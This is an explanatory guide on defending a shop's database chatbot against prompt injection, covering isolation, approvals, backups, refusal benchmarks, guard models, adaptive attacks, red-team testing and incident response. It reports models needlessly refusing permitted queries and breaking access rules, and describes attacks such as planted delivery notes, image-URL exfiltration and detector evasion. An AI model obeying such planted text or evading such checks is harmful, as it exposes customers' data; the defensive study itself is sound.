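Credentials often get into a sandbox by accident. Many developers store database passwords in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every process it starts. Generated code can then print the passwords.

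The shop should choose which settings the container receives, and none of them should contain secrets. The middleware can run the SQL itself and copy the result into the container as a file. The code in the container then has the data for one question but cannot request more.

The database machine shouldn't hold unrelated credentials either. If a file there contained a key for the shop's payment company, an attacker might read it through a flaw like the one VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes, even though the Python container held no secrets.

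### Network rules for code and fetch tools

Network rules can stop a hijacked chatbot from sending data to an attacker or contacting the company's internal services. Code that draws charts from a file needs no network access, so the shop can disable network access for the analysts' container. A tool that fetches web pages needs some access, so the shop should allow only listed destinations.

A fetch tool is dangerous because some internal services accept requests from their own machine without a login. TicketOracle's administrative page accepted connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, but the chatbot's fetch tool ran on the same machine, so its requests got through.

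A firewall between the company and the internet can't block such a request, because it never leaves the machine. The shop can run the tool in a container with its own network, where 127.0.0.1 refers to the container. A container that shares the host's network doesn't provide this protection. Even with a separate network, the shop needs network rules, because the tool may be able to reach other internal services at their ordinary addresses.

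Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking access to private addresses, internal names and cloud metadata services unless the application clearly needs them. A metadata service gives programs information about the cloud machine they run on, often including temporary credentials. Without this rule, code in a container with no stored keys might still be able to get credentials from the metadata service.

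Developers often make the mistake of checking only the text of an address. A permitted website may redirect the tool to an internal address, and an innocent-looking domain name may resolve to one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore advise them to convert each address to a standard form before checking it and to reject unsafe redirects. A network rule is a useful second check because it applies to the connection the tool actually makes.

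For parcel tracking, the model should supply only the tracking number, and the shop's code can build the carrier's URL from it. Internal administrative services should also require their own login, so that access no longer depends on where a request comes from.

The shop can test the rules by asking the chatbot to contact a server the shop controls. If the rules work, no request should arrive. In its test, Invicti got the chatbot's tool to contact an outside server, which recorded the IP address of the machine that made the request.

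Rules on the server don't cover the user's browser. If the chat window loads images from any address, an instruction in a delivery note could make the model include in its answer an image whose address contains a customer's details. The support employee's browser would send those details to the attacker when it loaded the image. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this attack and a similar one that uses a link the user clicks. The chat window should block outside images.

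### Human approval

Some actions, such as paying a large refund, are risky even when the chatbot has permission to take them, so a deployer can require a person to approve them. In a customer chatbot, that person has to be one of the deployer's employees, not the customer.

Approval works only if someone reads the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions and may stop reading requests they find annoying. Part of their evidence comes from a 2017 study of privacy notifications in apps. Those findings may not apply exactly to paid staff who review refunds, but they are likely to have a similar problem when nearly every request is harmless.

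Suppose the shop's chatbot proposes 400 refunds a day. An employee who spent one minute on each would need more than six and a half hours to check them all, and one who hurried would miss some of the bad ones. If the program automatically paid refunds below $100 after checking who owned the order, perhaps 20 would remain for the employee. The program should also limit the total it pays each customer automatically, or an attacker could claim many small refunds.

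The request should show what will happen, with the order number, amount and receiving account taken from the tool call, because a summary written by the model could hide the attack. The program should also check for invisible characters, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note can carry data past even an attentive reviewer.

The number of rows may be the most useful detail about a database change. An employee who expects to correct one address will probably question a request to change 10,000.

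### Reversible changes and backups

The middleware can check the number of rows automatically. It starts a transaction, runs the model's `UPDATE`, and reads the number of changed rows from the database. If one row changed, it commits the transaction, which makes the change permanent. If 10,000 rows changed, it rolls the transaction back, which restores the old addresses.

Rolling back a query's changes fails if the model's text can contain its own `COMMIT`. In Datadog Security Labs' demonstration, the tool's rollback came too late to restore the deleted tables. Limiting each query to one command therefore matters for undoing changes as well as for time limits.

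Counting rows also won't catch an attack on a single record, such as replacing customer 6's email address. The shop can keep the old address for a few weeks, send a notice of the change there, and block password resets through the new address for a day or two, so that the real customer has a chance to object before an attacker takes over the account.

A standby repeats deletions committed on the main server, usually within seconds, so it can't replace a backup. The shop needs separate backups that nobody can delete using the chatbot's database role or the credentials on the chatbot's server.

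Restoring the whole database to its state before an attack would also remove every genuine order placed since then. PostgreSQL can restore a backup to a chosen point in time on a separate server and allow read-only queries there. The shop can look up the old addresses there and use them to replace only the damaged ones. It should practise this before an attack, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete.

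Some actions still can't be undone. The shop can restore a deleted order, but it can't recall an email or take back a customer's address once an attacker has seen it. A refund may also be hard to recover after the money leaves the shop's account. These actions have to be checked before the chatbot takes them.

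## What prompts, model training and detector models add

Permissions, query checks and isolation limit what a hijacked chatbot can do, but they allow anything the user has a right to do. A planted delivery note can still make the shop's chatbot tell an employee that no orders are waiting, because the query it runs is harmless. A deployer can try to stop such attacks with rules in the prompt, extra training, or a second model that looks for signs of an attack, but all of these depend on a model making the right decision.

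### Why nobody can prove that a prompt rule holds

A developer can check a row policy by reading it, because the database applies it to every query in the same way. A prompt instruction such as "show customers only their own orders" is not enforced like this. The model generates its reply from the instruction and the customer's message together, so the message can affect whether the model follows the instruction.

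To prove that the rule always holds, the developer would have to show that no possible message leads to a forbidden query. There are too many messages to test them all. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different messages of 20 tokens. Pedro and colleagues know of no method for writing a prompt that is provably secure against every input. They expect more complex prompts to resist attacks better, but without any guarantee.

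Tests of some messages also say little about the rest, because a new wording can succeed where an earlier one failed.

The rule is still worth writing because it takes one sentence and lets the model explain the limit to an honest customer instead of sending a query that the database rejects.

### How often models break access rules

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models follow access rules given in the prompt. It builds on three collections of test questions, Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. LiveSQLBench imitates company work and includes commands that change data. Each of the 53 databases has five to nine roles, and each role has a list of the columns and operations it can use. A language model invented the ordinary job roles, four specialists reviewed them, and a program added two or three administrators with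 broad but incomplete access.

Pairing the questions with the roles gave 21,502 cases. A program used each question's reference query to determine whether the role had the necessary permissions. The model under test received the question, the schema and the role's permissions, and had to write SQL or refuse.

The table shows results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of all questions. "Broken" means the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or used something the role couldn't access. "Refused" means it turned down a permitted question.

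| Model | Spider, broken | Spider, refused | BIRD, broken | BIRD, refused | LiveSQLBench, broken | LiveSQLBench, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder | 33.6 | 0.6 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 45.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 2.1 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 3.8 |
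| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 | 10.4 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 25.4 | 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 0.3 |

These percentages understate how often a model fails to refuse when it should, because the totals include permitted questions. About 65% of the BIRD cases were forbidden, so GPT-5's 10.5% corresponds to as much as 16% of the forbidden questions. Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model specialised in SQL, answered nearly all of the forbidden questions.

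GPT-5-mini broke the rules on about 194 of BIRD's 1,534 questions, but most of these violations would not have exposed data. In about 126 cases, its query used only permitted columns, so the user would have received a wrong or irrelevant answer. About 69 queries named a forbidden column, and a database with the right permissions would have rejected them.

Question difficulty made little difference to how well GPT-5 followed the rules on BIRD, although it did matter on Spider. Fei and colleagues conclude that models follow the rules less well on harder questions, and GPT-5 did break them more often on BIRD's hardest questions (13.3%) than on its simple ones (9.4%). But harder questions involve more columns, so more of them are forbidden. Llama3-SQLCoder never refused, so the share of questions on which it broke the rules, 61% of the simple ones and 81% of the hardest, is roughly the share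 that was forbidden. GPT-5 therefore failed on about 15% of the forbidden simple questions and 16% of the forbidden hardest ones.

A small extra test comes closest to the shop's rule, because it restricted rows as well as columns. In 298 cases from five Spider databases, GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.2% of questions and needlessly refused 9.2%. The coder version of DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rules on 50.3%.

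Nobody in this study was trying to deceive the model, so the rates describe ordinary questions from people who lacked permission, but customer number 5 could choose the wording that works best. Newer models may do better, but even a rate of 2% would be too high if the prompt alone protected 10,000 customers' records.

#### Examples in the prompt and a shorter schema

Developers often add worked examples to a prompt. Fei and colleagues tried two, four and six examples on LiveSQLBench, split equally between permitted and forbidden questions. The examples raised one model's score for following the rules from 32% to 36%, lowered another's by nearly six points and hardly changed GPT-5-mini's. A developer can't tell in advance which effect the examples will have.

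Another common idea is to leave forbidden tables and columns out of the schema that the model sees. With this change, the coder version of DeepSeek V3.2 got correct results by breaking the rules 54 times on BIRD, down from 329. But models often guessed at missing columns or answered a different question instead of refusing, and GPT-5-mini's overall rate of broken rules rose from 12.7% to 26.8%.

The shop should still hide what the chatbot doesn't need, since doing so makes schema discovery harder. It should also expect more confident answers to questions the chatbot cannot answer.

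### Training a model to refuse

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on Spider questions. Each question had a role attached, and the right reply was either the SQL or a standard refusal.

Training cut Llama3-SQLCoder's rate of broken rules on Spider from 50.4% to 5.6%, but raised its needless refusals from zero to 20.4% of all questions. Since about 53% of the questions were permitted, the model refused nearly four in ten legitimate requests. On BIRD, which it had not trained on, it still broke the rules on 13.9% of questions and refused about 41% of the permitted ones. It seems to have learned to refuse more often, but only partly to recognize which requests are forbidden.

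*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty in moving to new databases. Their fine-tuned Mistral 7B caught 93% of forbidden questions on Spider, and 94% of its refusals were justified. On BIRD it caught 81%, and only 56% of its refusals were justified.

A deployer with a single database could train on it, which should work better than these transfers. But the deployer would have to retrain whenever the schema or the roles changed, whereas changing a database permission takes one command.

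### A second model that checks the query

Klisura and colleagues also split the job between two models. The first writes SQL without seeing any access rules. The second, the verifier, receives the SQL, the user's identity and the rules. It lists the tables and columns in the query, then allows or denies the query. They compared this setup with a single model that does both jobs.

Their tests used Spider and BIRD databases with four roles each, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. The table gives the BIRD results for prompts without worked examples, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

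| Model writing the SQL | Forbidden questions let through, alone | With verifier | Refusals that were needless, alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 5.3% | 35.1% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 6.4% | 5.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 48.9% | 23.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.7% | 13.1% | 49.8% | 23.1% |

The verifier helped every model here, the weakest most, but it didn't help in every setting. On Spider, DeepSeek-R1 let through 8.1% of forbidden questions without the verifier and 13.2% with it. When the prompts contained examples, adding a verifier lowered GPT-4o-mini's combined score for refusals on both collections.

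The choice of verifier matters a great deal. With Llama 3.1 8B checking GPT-4o-mini's queries on BIRD, 2.9% of forbidden questions got through, but 51% of the refusals were of permitted questions. If about half the questions were forbidden, as in the study's training data, a program that refused everything would have scored about the same.

Long policies also made refusals less accurate. The F1 score for refusals dropped from 0.904 with short policies to 0.690 with policies averaging 22,700 characters. The study's separate leakage figures are hard to use because they conflict with another result from the same test. According to the leakage figures, 33% of forbidden queries got through under the long policies, but according to the other result, the verifier refused 97.4% of them.

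The researchers found that small models such as Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the SQL anyway. Middleware that searches a reply for SQL would run it. A deployer can prevent this with ordinary code that stops processing a reply as soon as it finds a refusal.

A larger objection is that the verifier's job needs no model. The policies in the BIRD tests were PostgreSQL `GRANT` commands, which a database enforces exactly, and a program produced the correct answers for the test. For rules about tables, columns and rows, the shop should use the database. A verifier is more useful for a rule that the database can't express, such as one that lets support employees look up an order only to resolve a complaint. The study didn't test such rules.

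### A guard model that reads the results

LangShield's guard model checks the query results for planted instructions instead of checking the query. If it finds something suspicious, the middleware stops before the results reach the chatbot. The guard model has no access to the database, so an attacker who deceives it can only cause a missed warning.

Pedro and colleagues wrote three versions of the detector. The first received only the query results. The second also received the user's question, which makes unrelated text in the results easier to spot. The third had to write a sentence of "thoughts" about the results before classifying them.

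They tested each version on 60 malicious texts from their hired analysts and compared it with Rebuff, an open-source prompt injection detector. The table shows the share of texts each detected, using two models to read them.

| Guard | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 55% | 98% |
| Question and results | 88% | 95% |
| Question, results and thoughts | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

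The extra information clearly helped GPT-3.5. GPT-4's result fell from 98% to 93%, a difference of only three texts out of 60 (59 versus 56).

Rebuff's instructions to its model don't mention SQL. Rebuff also checks each text against a store of known attacks, which works poorly when the planted text is mixed in with the contents of other rows. The comparison somewhat favours the new guard, because the researchers chose its third version after seeing that it caught all 60 texts.

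The guard adds a noticeable delay of about 2.5 seconds per text, or 147 seconds for all 60. The researchers then put a small, fast classifier in front of the guard, which cut the total to 64 seconds when the classifier examined each row separately. The saving comes from texts the classifier flags, which the guard no longer has to check. But all 60 texts were malicious. Harmless results normally pass the classifier and still go to the guard, so the shop's employees would see little of that saving.

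In the largest test, the third version with the classifier detected all but five of 1,120 malicious texts (99.55%) and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results.

### What those error rates mean for the shop

If each hostile delivery note independently had a 0.45% chance of slipping past the guard, an attacker would need about 154 notes for an even chance of at least one success (0.9955¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.5). The guard's five misses are also compatible with a true rate of about 1%, in which case the attacker would need about 69 notes. Because each note requires an order, the guard looks like a strong defence.

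The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. The guard would probably treat the same note the same way each time, so an attacker who sent one failed note 154 times would keep failing, while one who found a wording that works could reuse it. The 0.45% is the share of a particular collection that got through, so it can't be read as the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

To reach 1,120 texts, the researchers had a language model rewrite the analysts' texts while keeping their structure, so the collection was less varied than one might expect from its size. A guard that recognises one text will probably recognise most of its rewrites, so the test provides little evidence of whether the guard would recognise an attack with a new structure.

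An attacker may not need to place many orders either. Because the researchers published their code, anyone attacking a shop that uses the same guard could try thousands of notes on a private copy and send the shop only the one that worked.

The absence of false alarms in 150 harmless results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the true rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. If the support staff's chatbot read 1,000 query results a day and one of them contained an attack, a 2% rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every real one, and employees would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

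GPT-4 wrote the 150 harmless results, and real delivery notes are messier. For example, "Ignore the bell, it's broken, and tell my neighbour to sign" is an instruction that begins with a word common in attacks. The shop should measure the guard's false alarms on a few thousand of its own notes before relying on it.

### A detector for users' messages

Motlagh and colleagues built a detector specifically for SQL attacks, which checks what the user types. Its three layers are a search for suspicious words and symbols in the message, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise attacks, and a filter on the resulting SQL.

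The word search by itself caught only 39% of the messages that told the chatbot to ignore its instructions, and none that described a forbidden item indirectly. The small model did much better, with F1 scores from 81% for mixed attacks to 98% for messages that told the chatbot to ignore its instructions. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless messages.

Together, the small model and the SQL filter caught every attack in four of the five groups and 95% of the indirect descriptions, and the false alarm rate stayed at 2.7%. Adding the word search caught no more attacks and raised the false alarm rate to 4.86%. At 2,000 customer messages a day, the shop would block about 97 honest messages instead of 54. The shop should therefore test what each layer contributes, because a layer can block more honest messages without catching more attacks.

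The researchers used a fixed set of attacks, so nobody adjusted a message after seeing it blocked. They also connected the chatbot to the database as the root user, the most powerful account. In a system like that, the deployer could lose its whole database if one attack gets through.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures how well a detector handles known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees whether each attempt worked and changes the next one. Most adaptive tests involve web pages or other text rather than SQL, but the detectors are of the same kind.

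*BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a detector for a web-browsing agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector read each page before the agent did and replaced suspicious pages with a notice. It blocked 94.53% of the original malicious pages. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks successful within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
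| Attacks successful within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

These figures also show that the attacker's attempts were not independent. If each page had a separate 5.47% chance of passing the detector, at least one of eight would pass in 36% of tasks. The attacker succeeded in 60%, because it learned from its failures. Over 64 attempts, the same calculation gives 97%, but the attacker succeeded in only 84%, apparently because some tasks stayed hard however often it tried.

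The detector helped more when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, cutting the success rate from 82% to 67%. When the attacker only wanted a false answer, 91% of attacks still succeeded with the detector. This is a serious weakness for the shop because permissions can't prevent false answers.

Other adaptive tests mostly had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against three of four named detectors when the attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which attackers bypassed each of eight published defences more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, since an attacker would have to get the same text past all of them.

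*PIShield* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. This detector examines the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text, instead of prompting a model to classify the text. Its developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works and report that it consistently missed few attacks. The result needs independent confirmation, because developers rarely attack their own defence as hard as outsiders do.

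Training has also made models harder to deceive, though not immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries and 66% when the attacker could send the largest number allowed. Limiting how many messages a customer can send therefore makes the model's resistance more effective.

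*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine combinations of defences against an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

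The shop could use a similar program to block any reply to customer number 5 that contains someone else's email address. Such a filter works best on data with a recognisable form. It wouldn't detect a false statement about whether any orders are waiting.

### Where these measures are worth using

Detectors are most useful against careless attackers and attacks that permissions don't block. If strangers plant 100 hostile delivery notes copied from the internet each year, and the support staff's chatbot would obey ten of them, a guard that catches 95% of such notes would leave about one success every two years. Against someone who keeps adjusting the wording, the shop should expect a much smaller improvement, closer to the fall from 94% to 84% in the browsing test.

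For the support staff's chatbot, the guard is probably worth a delay of a few seconds, because employees need to read the notes. The guard should check each note separately, and the middleware should remove only the suspicious ones and tell the employee. If it discarded the whole result, a customer could disable the chatbot by writing an obvious attack in one note.

A detector is harder to justify on the customers' chatbot. If that chatbot uses fixed tools with ownership checks, or a database role with row policies, a hostile message can't reach other people's records. A detector would then block some honest customers to prevent attacks that mostly harm the person who types them. The shop would do better to limit messages and check outgoing replies.

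Neither chatbot should get wider permissions just because it has a guard. If the shop let the support chatbot issue refunds because its guard had a 99.55% detection rate, an attacker who found one of the 0.45% of attacks that the guard misses could use the chatbot to issue themselves refunds.

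## Testing the system and watching it in use

A deployer can test a database chatbot with or without its model. To test without the model, the tester logs in to the database with the chatbot's own role and sends forbidden commands. The result is definite, because the database treats the same command under the same permissions the same way every time. To test with the model, the tester attacks through the chat window, as a hostile customer would. This test can only measure how often an attack succeeds, because a message that fails once may get through the model the next time.

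The shop should start by directly testing what the chatbot's database role can do. If the role can delete the `orders` table, it hardly matters how often a tester can get the model to do it.

### Direct tests

The tester should work on a copy of the database with the same roles and permissions, because a `DELETE` that ought to fail may succeed. The tester logs in to the copy as the chatbot's role, sets the customer's identity the way the middleware does, and runs commands with known correct results. For customer number 5, the list might start like this:

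| Command | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Read customer 5's own orders | Seven rows |
| Read customer 6's orders | No rows |
| Read the delivery notes | Permission error |
| Change an email address | Permission error |
| Replace the stored identity with customer 6's, then read that customer's row | Error or no rows |
| Ask each available function for customer 6's details | Error or no rows |
| Run a query that needs ten seconds | Cancelled at the time limit |

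The first command has to succeed, because if it fails too, the connection may be broken and the other errors prove nothing. A misspelt table name also causes an error, so the tester should check that each error has the expected cause. Customer 6 needs at least one order in the copy, or the result would be "no rows" even without a row policy.

Running each command once is enough until someone changes the permissions, tables or functions. A script can rerun the commands after every such change, but a fixed list of commands can't cover tables added later. The script should therefore get the names of all tables from the database and compare the chatbot's rights on each one with the permitted list. In PostgreSQL, the function `has_any_column_privilege` reports whether a role can read any column of a given table.

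The tools need the same kind of testing. The tester can call `get_order` from customer 5's session with one of customer 6's order numbers, or give the fetch tool an internal address, and check that the code refuses. The tester can also send the query checker two commands in one string.

Direct tests can't find attacks that use only permitted commands, such as a delivery note that makes the chatbot give a false answer, so the shop needs chat tests as well.

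### Two analysts against five applications

Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them. The analysts practised on the job marketplace, and then each had up to three hours per application. They tried to make the chatbot change data, and they tried to use planted text to make it give a false answer and run several queries.

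The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write attacks. It could try up to 40 prompts per scenario, where a scenario is one attack on one application with one model. Of 27 scenarios, 23 were applicable. The analysts succeeded in 22 of those 23, and Mistral 7B succeeded in 11.

| Attack | Applicable scenarios | Analysts succeeded | Generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change data from the chat | 8 | 8 | 6 |
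| Falsify an answer | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Run several queries | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Limits in the applications' code ruled out the other four scenarios. Dataherald blocked write queries, which excluded two, and Na2SQL allowed only one query per message, which excluded the other two. The analysts failed only once, in a multi-query attack on an application that sometimes crashed with GPT-3.5 whatever the prompt.

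The generator succeeded in nine of 11 scenarios with GPT-3.5 but only two of 12 with GPT-4, whereas the analysts succeeded in all 12. A deployer who relied on the generator alone would have underestimated how vulnerable GPT-4 was. Automated attacks can find weaknesses, but their failure is poor evidence that there are none.

The study didn't test the shop's most important rule, the one about whose data a user can read, because none of the five applications had such a rule. The models are also obsolete, and the researchers chose the applications mainly for their popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, so 22 of 23 isn't an estimate for chatbots in general.

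### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose the shop's testers send 20 attacks and all of them fail. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 attacks, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A chatbot vulnerable to 14% of attacks would still block all 20 about one time in 20. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a medical paper, uses the same formula for a side effect that none of *n* patients suffers.

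| Attacks, all failed | Upper limit on the true rate | Messages an attacker needs at that rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 |
| 59 | 5% | 14 |
| 100 | 3% | 23 |
| 299 | 1% | 69 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 693 |

To put an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate, the shop needs about 300 attacks without a success. A script that sends one every ten seconds could finish in 50 minutes. If an attack succeeds and the shop changes the prompt, it has to restart the count, because the earlier results came from a different system.

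The last column shows why testing can't replace permissions. At the upper limit, the attacker needs only about a quarter as many messages as the testers sent, no matter how long the test ran.

The calculation also assumes that the testers' attacks resemble the attacker's. In the red-team study, 40 failed prompts from the generator would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 7%. But the analysts succeeded in 11 of the 12 scenarios where the generator failed, so that limit would have applied only to the generator's prompts and not to those a skilled person could write.

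Each attack should start in a new conversation, so that a refusal doesn't affect the response to the next attack. Testers should also check the database and the logs for signs of success, because the chat reply may not show it, as in TicketOracle's blind scenario.

#### Repeated attempts and untried techniques

Some tests count only one attempt per attack, which understates the risk if an attacker can keep trying. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test with five harmful tasks hidden in data that an assistant read. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

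As in the browsing test described earlier, some tasks probably stayed hard no matter how often the attacker tried. The shop should therefore report each attack separately, as CAISI recommends. An average success rate of 10% could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that one attack in ten always exposes other customers' records.

A success rate also covers only the techniques that testers tried. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a single technique, disguising the planted text as a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The attacker had apparently not exploited that technique fully when it was free to choose. A test report should therefore list the techniques tried and the number of attempts at each.

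Some of those techniques need a whole conversation, such as the attack that buries the deployer's rules under long results. Dave and colleagues point to CMPL, a tool that simulates hostile multi-turn conversations to test whether an agent leaks private data.

Public contests are another source of attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so the shop should prefer attacks that have worked on a robust model. The contest covered agents that use tools, write code or operate computers, so the testers would have to adapt the attacks to a database.

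### Testing again after a model change

When the shop changes the model, the results of direct tests remain valid because the database's permissions stay the same, but the results of chat tests don't carry over to the new model.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it. A deployer who tested the model only with the old attacks would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

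Wang and colleagues ran the data agent DB-GPT with four models and sent each the same attacks. Requests designed to trap the agent in a loop succeeded in 14 of 25 tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and in none with GPT-5.2. SQL planted in the data succeeded in 6 of 25 tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and 12 of 25 with GPT-5.2. The second difference could be due to chance, but the models in TicketOracle also resisted some attacks much better than others.

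The shop should ask its supplier for a fixed model version, so the model doesn't change without notice. Before moving to a new version, it should repeat the old attacks and let testers write new ones. A new system prompt or a new tool requires the same tests.

### What to log

An investigator has to be able to trace a disclosed record back to the message that caused the disclosure. For each message, the shop should log:

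- the logged-in user, the session and the time;
- the full text the model received, its reply and the model version;
- each query or tool call, both as the model wrote it and as the middleware sent it;
- the error, or the number of rows returned and their record numbers.

David C also suggests logging the model's full input and output where necessary, along with its use of tools. He points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. The shop will miss this warning if it logs only successful queries.

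The full text includes query results, so the log will contain customers' data. The shop should keep the log where the chatbot's role can't read or change it, let few employees open it, and delete old entries after a fixed period. It should also put the record numbers in their own field, so that an investigator can search for everyone who received customer 6's data.

### Alarms and rate limits

Most signs of an attack can also have an innocent cause, so the response should depend on how often they occur. The numbers below are starting points that the shop should adjust after a few weeks of normal use.

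| Sign in a customer's session | Possible honest cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups of orders that belong to others | A mistyped order number | Alert staff after five different numbers in a day |
| A run of consecutive order numbers | Hardly any | End the session after the third |
| Questions about tables and columns, or random strings | Curiosity | Alert staff if they continue |
| Queries for tables that don't exist | The model's own mistakes | Compare with the usual number |
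| A model-written query that mentions the identity setting | None | Block the query and alert staff |

An attacker could request order numbers in random sequence or spread the requests over several accounts, so the shop should count all refused look-ups, both per account and across the whole chatbot.

Rate limits give employees time to react. At a true success rate of 1% per message, an attacker needs 69 messages for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a script could send them within minutes. If each customer can send only 20 messages a day, the attacker needs until the fourth day, and the failed attempts appear in the log in the meantime. With ten accounts, though, the attacker could send all 69 on the first day. The shop could give new accounts a lower limit until their first delivery.

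The shop should limit the number of records a session can return, as well as the number of messages. Customer number 5 has seven orders, so if their session has returned 100 different order numbers, something is wrong, even if the messages look normal.

### Marker records

A marker record is a fake record that no legitimate query should return. The shop might add 100 fake customers, each with an email address that exists nowhere else, to its 10,000 real ones. Before passing query results to the model, the middleware checks them for these addresses.

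In the customers' chatbot, row-level security should hide the fake customers from everyone. If one appears in a result, the policy has failed, and the shop should switch off the chatbot immediately. Unlike most alarms, this one almost never has an innocent cause.

Markers work best against bulk copying. Someone who copies 100 of the 10,100 records at random has about a 63% chance of getting at least one marker, and copying 500 raises that to more than 99%. An attacker who wants only customer 6's address will almost certainly avoid them all. Totals and averages don't trigger the alarm either, because they include the fake customers without returning their addresses.

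Analysts' reports may legitimately read every customer record, so planting fake customers would cause constant false alarms in the analysts' chatbot. The shop can instead create a decoy table that no report needs and raise an alarm when a query uses it. The model might query the table unnecessarily while helping an honest analyst, but the shop would want to know about that too.

If the fake email addresses belong to a domain the shop controls, they can also reveal a leak that the middleware missed. Any message sent to one suggests somebody has copied the customer list.

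### First steps after a suspected attack

Employees should practise these steps in advance, because an attacker may still be active when the alarm sounds.

1. **Disconnect the chatbot.** Block its database role from logging in and end its open connections, since in PostgreSQL a blocked role's existing connections keep working. Also stop its other tools, such as email and refunds. If the chatbot has its own role, the website can stay open.
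2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs and the affected records before anyone repairs them. A planted delivery note may be the only trace of who started the attack.
3. **Find the source of the instruction.** Check whether it came from the user's message or from text the model read. In a stored attack, the session belongs to an innocent person, so the shop shouldn't suspend that account without checking.
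4. **List what the attacker read and changed.** Use the logged queries and record numbers. Search for the same wording in other sessions and in every field that customers can fill in.
5. **Limit further harm.** Replace any password or key the chatbot could have reached, reverse changed email addresses, and block password resets for those accounts.
6. **Check the duty to report.** Under the EU's data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
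7. **Fix the cause before reconnecting.** Remove the excess permission or add the missing check, then add a direct test that would have caught the fault.

### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor should ask for a demonstration of each control, because a design document may describe one that nobody switched on. A "no" to any of the first five questions means the chatbot isn't ready for outside users, even if it does well in chat tests or has a guard model with a high detection rate. The assessor can use more judgement on the later questions, depending on how much harm the chatbot could do.

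| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the chatbot have its own database role, with only the rights its task needs? | The list of rights, and a forbidden command that fails |
| 2. Does the user's identity come from the login session, where the model can't change it? | A failed attempt to replace it with another user's |
| 3. Does every table, view, function and tool withhold other users' records? | Direct tests from one user's session with another user's record numbers |
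| 4. Does code outside the model reject forbidden commands and several commands in one string? | The checker's response to examples of both |
| 5. Can generated code and fetch tools reach only what they need? | Failed attempts to read a password and contact an internal address |
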